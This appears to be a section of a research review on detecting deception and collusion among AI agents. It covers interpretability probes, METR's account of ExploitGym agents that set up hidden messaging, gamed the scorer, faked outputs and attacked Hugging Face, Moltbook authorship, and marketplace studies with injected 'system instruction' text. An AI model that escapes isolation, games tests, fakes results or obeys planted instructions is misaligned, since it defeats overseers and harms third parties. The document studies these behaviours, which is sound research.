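Hidden-role games are a natural place to look for deception between agents. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used activations to detect deception in Among Us. An impostor's prompt contains its role, so a detector may only be recovering that role unless it can distinguish impostors that are lying from impostors that are telling the truth.

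In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) probe every agent in a group and combine the scores to detect secret cooperation. In one test, agents used hidden signals in public messages to count cards at blackjack. Language models reading the transcripts couldn't detect the collusion without examples, while the best combination of probe scores reached an AUC of at least 0.99 for each of four open models.

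The best way to combine the agents' scores depends on how many agents are colluding. Suppose two agents in a group of ten score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. The average is only 0.26, which could look harmless. The highest score stands out, but a single false alarm can also produce a high score. If each honest agent has an independent 3 per cent chance of a false alarm, a group of ten honest agents has a 26 per cent chance of at least one. Rose and colleagues found no rule that worked best in every setting.

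The agents in the training data colluded because they were instructed to. The probes transferred only partly to settings where agents colluded without being instructed to. Transcripts may also reveal little in those settings. In one of them, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

### Adding probes to tests of sincerity

Probes could help to separate lies from mistakes. A seller that writes "excellent" when its report reads "poor" may have lied or lost track of the report in a long prompt. A probe applied just before the message could estimate which condition the activations represent. "Excellent" would suggest a mistake, while "poor" would fit either a lie or a seller that ignores the report. To distinguish between those two, the researchers would need to steer the activations towards "excellent" and see whether the message changes.

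Researchers using a probe to detect lies would first have to show that it detects insincerity rather than falsehood. They could test it on a seller that sincerely repeats a mistaken report, and on one that believes a mistaken report but contradicts it and so happens to tell the truth. The probe should flag only the second seller.

A probe could also estimate an agent's answer as the agent speaks, without adding a question to its prompt and without the delay that affected the private answers in the birthplace discussions. In the announcement games, researchers could record activations before an agent writes its plan and test whether the activations predict a broken promise.

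These measurements require access to a model's activations. Researchers could start with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that took part in the birthplace discussions, but only the developers could run the same tests on the GPT-5.2 and Claude agents that broke their promises.

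## Agents communicating outside controlled experiments

In the laptop example, the experimenter has the inspection report and can compare it with what the seller writes. When agents talk during real work, usually nobody has such a report, but observers can see far more messages, exchanges that last for days, and consequences that few experimenters would have risked.

### A message board that nobody planned

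The largest record comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages. Over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a single unreleased model.

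These agents had little reason to mislead one another. Many had tasks that could not be done by the intended method, and they aimed to make the scoring program pass their work anyway. A trick that worked for one would probably work for the rest, so their situation was closer to a Stag Hunt than to the Diner's Dilemma.

The agents still told one another things that were false. They had concluded from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would read each agent's transcript and reject any answer it had reached in an unintended way. One agent passed this on as fact to a successor, which later organised hundreds of others. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never implemented the check. The agents spent days trying to get around it, although they already had a way to produce answers that would have passed.

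### Which false claims the agents corrected

Other mistakes lasted only hours. The agents' machines sometimes restarted without warning, and an early theory was that they were running short of memory. The theory lost support when agents reported that their machines had restarted with plenty of memory free. Another agent predicted the next wave of restarts from very little evidence, and others soon showed that the prediction was wrong. A later prediction did more harm because some agents brought their plans forward in response before it proved wrong.

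The difference seems to be how easily anyone could test the claim. An agent could test a predicted restart by waiting to see whether it happened, but it could learn how the scorer worked only by submitting its answer, which normally ended its run. METR picked out these cases as interesting, so they don't show what share of false claims the agents caught.

The agents did more checking than the ordinary participants in the birthplace discussions. They reproduced one another's technical results before relying on them, and one coordinator asked two others to audit its work. Agents that had raised false alarms apologised and corrected the record.

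Identity was harder to check, since any agent could post under any name. After one agent accidentally posted as another and triggered an unwanted action, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages. A valid signature let readers confirm that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but not that the message was true. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one reader seems to have acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

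### How the agents came to act together

A few agents handed out much of the work. The most prominent coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a task, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. One agent announced a countdown before replacing a teammate's missing file, and went ahead when nobody objected. Another allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, so the lack of objections was little evidence that the others agreed.

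Most agents that joined the attack did so without being ordered to. After one agent reported a breakthrough and a second reproduced it, hundreds dropped other work to join. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI classifier labeled 97 as interested in learning about the scorer, 25 as directly assigned and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR didn't have time to check these labels closely.

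The agents' interests diverged when coordinators needed volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the scorer would reject its answer anyway and that hundreds of others would benefit. The first agent's private reasoning ends with a decision to keep the promise, though METR didn't confirm that it did. The claim about the scorer was wrong, because there was no transcript check and the volunteer could still have passed. But the claim was probably sincere, since most agents on the board believed in the check.

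A second volunteer promised to report the result of a dangerous test but never did. Its run ended right after the test, apparently because of it. This would count as a broken promise under the measure used in the announcement games.

### Whether the agents lied to one another

METR had access to the private reasoning of nearly every participant, which observers rarely get. It held about 1,300 transcripts, and when it sampled 100 messages, it found the exact action that had produced 93 of them. But none of its twelve systematic searches of the full set looked for agents deceiving one another, though one covered deception of humans. The absence of reported lies between agents is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

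At least one agent considered not sharing a method with the others until it had finished using it, because a rush of other agents might lead someone to close the loophole.

The searches also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5 per cent of the participants. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and warns that the model's summaries may be too charitable.

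The records also cannot show what effect the agents' communication had. METR's main set contains only agents that used the board, so they cannot be compared with similar agents that worked alone. Some experiments clearly needed several agents, but it is unknown how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face without the board.

### Who writes the posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious or founded a religion. Studies give good reasons to doubt the premise of *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) that Moltbook is a society with no human users in the interaction loop.

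Agents on the forum follow configuration files that people write. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), these files specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, although some operators specify less than others. A post about being conscious may therefore match the agent's instructions and still reveal nothing about the model. Readers who can't see the file can't check whether the post matches it.

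People could also write posts themselves. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, recounts how journalists at 404 Media found a security flaw that let humans post as any agent. Instructions printed in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) show that the forum has used a test in which an account must solve a garbled arithmetic problem within five minutes. This test can't detect a person who dictates the post and lets an agent solve the problem.

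Li tried to infer authorship from timing. Many agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so regular posting suggests that nobody is intervening. The measure is

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

Gaps between posts of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of variation of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent.

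The first figure is probably too low, because an agent that wakes on schedule may find nothing worth posting. If it posts on a random share q of its visits, its coefficient is √(1 − q). An agent that posts on a quarter of its visits would score 0.87 without any human involvement, and only an agent that posts on more than three quarters of its visits would count as autonomous.

Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This suggests that irregular agents have more attentive operators, but not that those operators write the posts. The shutdown could also distort the measure of irregularity, because an agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 would score 1.4 if the calculation included the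 shutdown.

Two other possible signs of human influence, promotional or task-like wording and the characteristics of the owner's Twitter account, had no significant relationship with timing. Li concludes that the three measures capture different kinds of influence, but the result could also mean that one of them doesn't work. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) more cautiously argues that public traces alone can't separate human prompting from agent autonomy.

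### Few replies to respond to

Moltbook offers little evidence on how agents respond to one another's claims, because agents there seldom converse. In Li's data, 93.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second almost never commented in return. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the forum may be largely a "thin simulacrum" of human online behaviour.

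The agents' instructions may produce some of this pattern. *Behavioral Determinants* instructed its own agents to find three interesting posts, comment on them and upvote what they liked. An agent following those steps will comment even if it has nothing to challenge, and the steps don't include returning for replies.

Many comments on human forums also go unanswered. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how agents on Moltbook describe their own identity, names the lack of a comparable human forum as its most important gap. It also didn't verify that the accounts were non-human. The most active account in the study posted 6,384 times in 15 days, about once every three and a half minutes, which suggests automation but doesn't show who chose the content.

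### Sellers' claims in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which buyer agents order from seller agents representing restaurants or contractors. All the customers and businesses are invented. Buyers can search, send messages and pay, but they cannot check sellers' claims.

A false claim can cost the customer money. The order is worth twice its average price to the customer, but only if it meets every requirement. Suppose the customer needs parking and the restaurant charges the average price of 20. The customer gains 20 if the restaurant has parking and loses 20 if it doesn't, so the buyer should order only if it thinks the claim of parking is more likely to be true than false.

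Ordinary sellers' answers seem to have been useful. When buyers started with the three best matches, those using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. These buyers had to ask sellers for details such as prices and amenities, so most of the answers they relied on must have been accurate.

The researchers also gave some sellers dishonest text, including fake awards, invented reviews and warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Other text was disguised as system instructions to choose that seller. They report vulnerabilities across models. The two kinds of text test different weaknesses. A buyer may give too much weight to a fake award, which any seller could easily claim, or it may obey a planted instruction because it mistakes the seller's message for an order from its own side.

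Buyers often did not compare sellers. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, so responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. An honest seller that answers slowly may lose the sale before the buyer considers any seller's claims.

### A market with real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees for a week in December 2025. They agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel but honoured the deals from only one run, so the other three involved simulated trades of real goods.

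In one exchange, a seller's agent volunteered that a folding bike was about ten years old and needed work. The buyer's agent cited these faults and bargained the price down from $75 to $65. The laptop seller at the start of this report would have kept quiet about such faults. But the people these agents represented were colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods, and Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially adversarial.

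Another agent, while arranging an outing with a colleague's dog, explained a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new home with an interesting chair. Anthropic describes such details as confabulated and suspects that the model was playing a human. The agents still reached a deal, and the outing took place. The false story gave the agent no obvious advantage, so calling it a lie would assume a motive that isn't in the record.

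Stronger models got better prices. When Claude Opus 4.5 was the seller, the average price was $24.18 if the buyer ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and $18.63 if it ran on Opus. Haiku may have believed sellers too readily or just haggled badly. Participants rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, so customer complaints wouldn't reveal the problem. Comparing each advertisement with the item its owner brought in would have tested the sellers' honesty directly.

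### When a record can settle a question of sincerity

| Setting | Consequences | Who wrote the messages | Evidence of what the speaker knew | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | Real | Mostly traceable | Transcripts with private reasoning | No agents without the board |
| Moltbook | Real | Often uncertain | None in public posts | No matching human forum |
| Magentic Marketplace | Simulated | Known | Business data set by the researchers | Sellers without dishonest text |
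| Project Deal | Real in one run of four | Known | Owners' interviews and instructions | Random assignment of models in two runs |

Public posts on Moltbook can't settle whether an agent was sincere, however many there are. Readers don't know what the agent had been told, and often don't know whether an agent wrote the post.

Researchers could use the Hugging Face transcripts to check whether some of the agents' messages were accurate. METR's classification includes 6,716 messages that report results, such as the outcome of a test. For many of these, the sender's transcript should contain the output it had just seen, which would serve as its private signal. Researchers could compare each message with that output and count false reports. They would have to allow for gaps in the transcripts and for the roughly 7 per cent of transcripts in which agents had faked some outputs. The comparison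 would also miss anything an agent chose not to post.

Researchers could get similar evidence from Moltbook by running their own agents there, as *Behavioral Determinants* did. If they gave each agent a fact that nobody else on the forum had, they could check whether its posts matched that fact and whether other accounts questioned posts that misstated it. They would know their own agents' instructions but not who controlled the accounts that replied.
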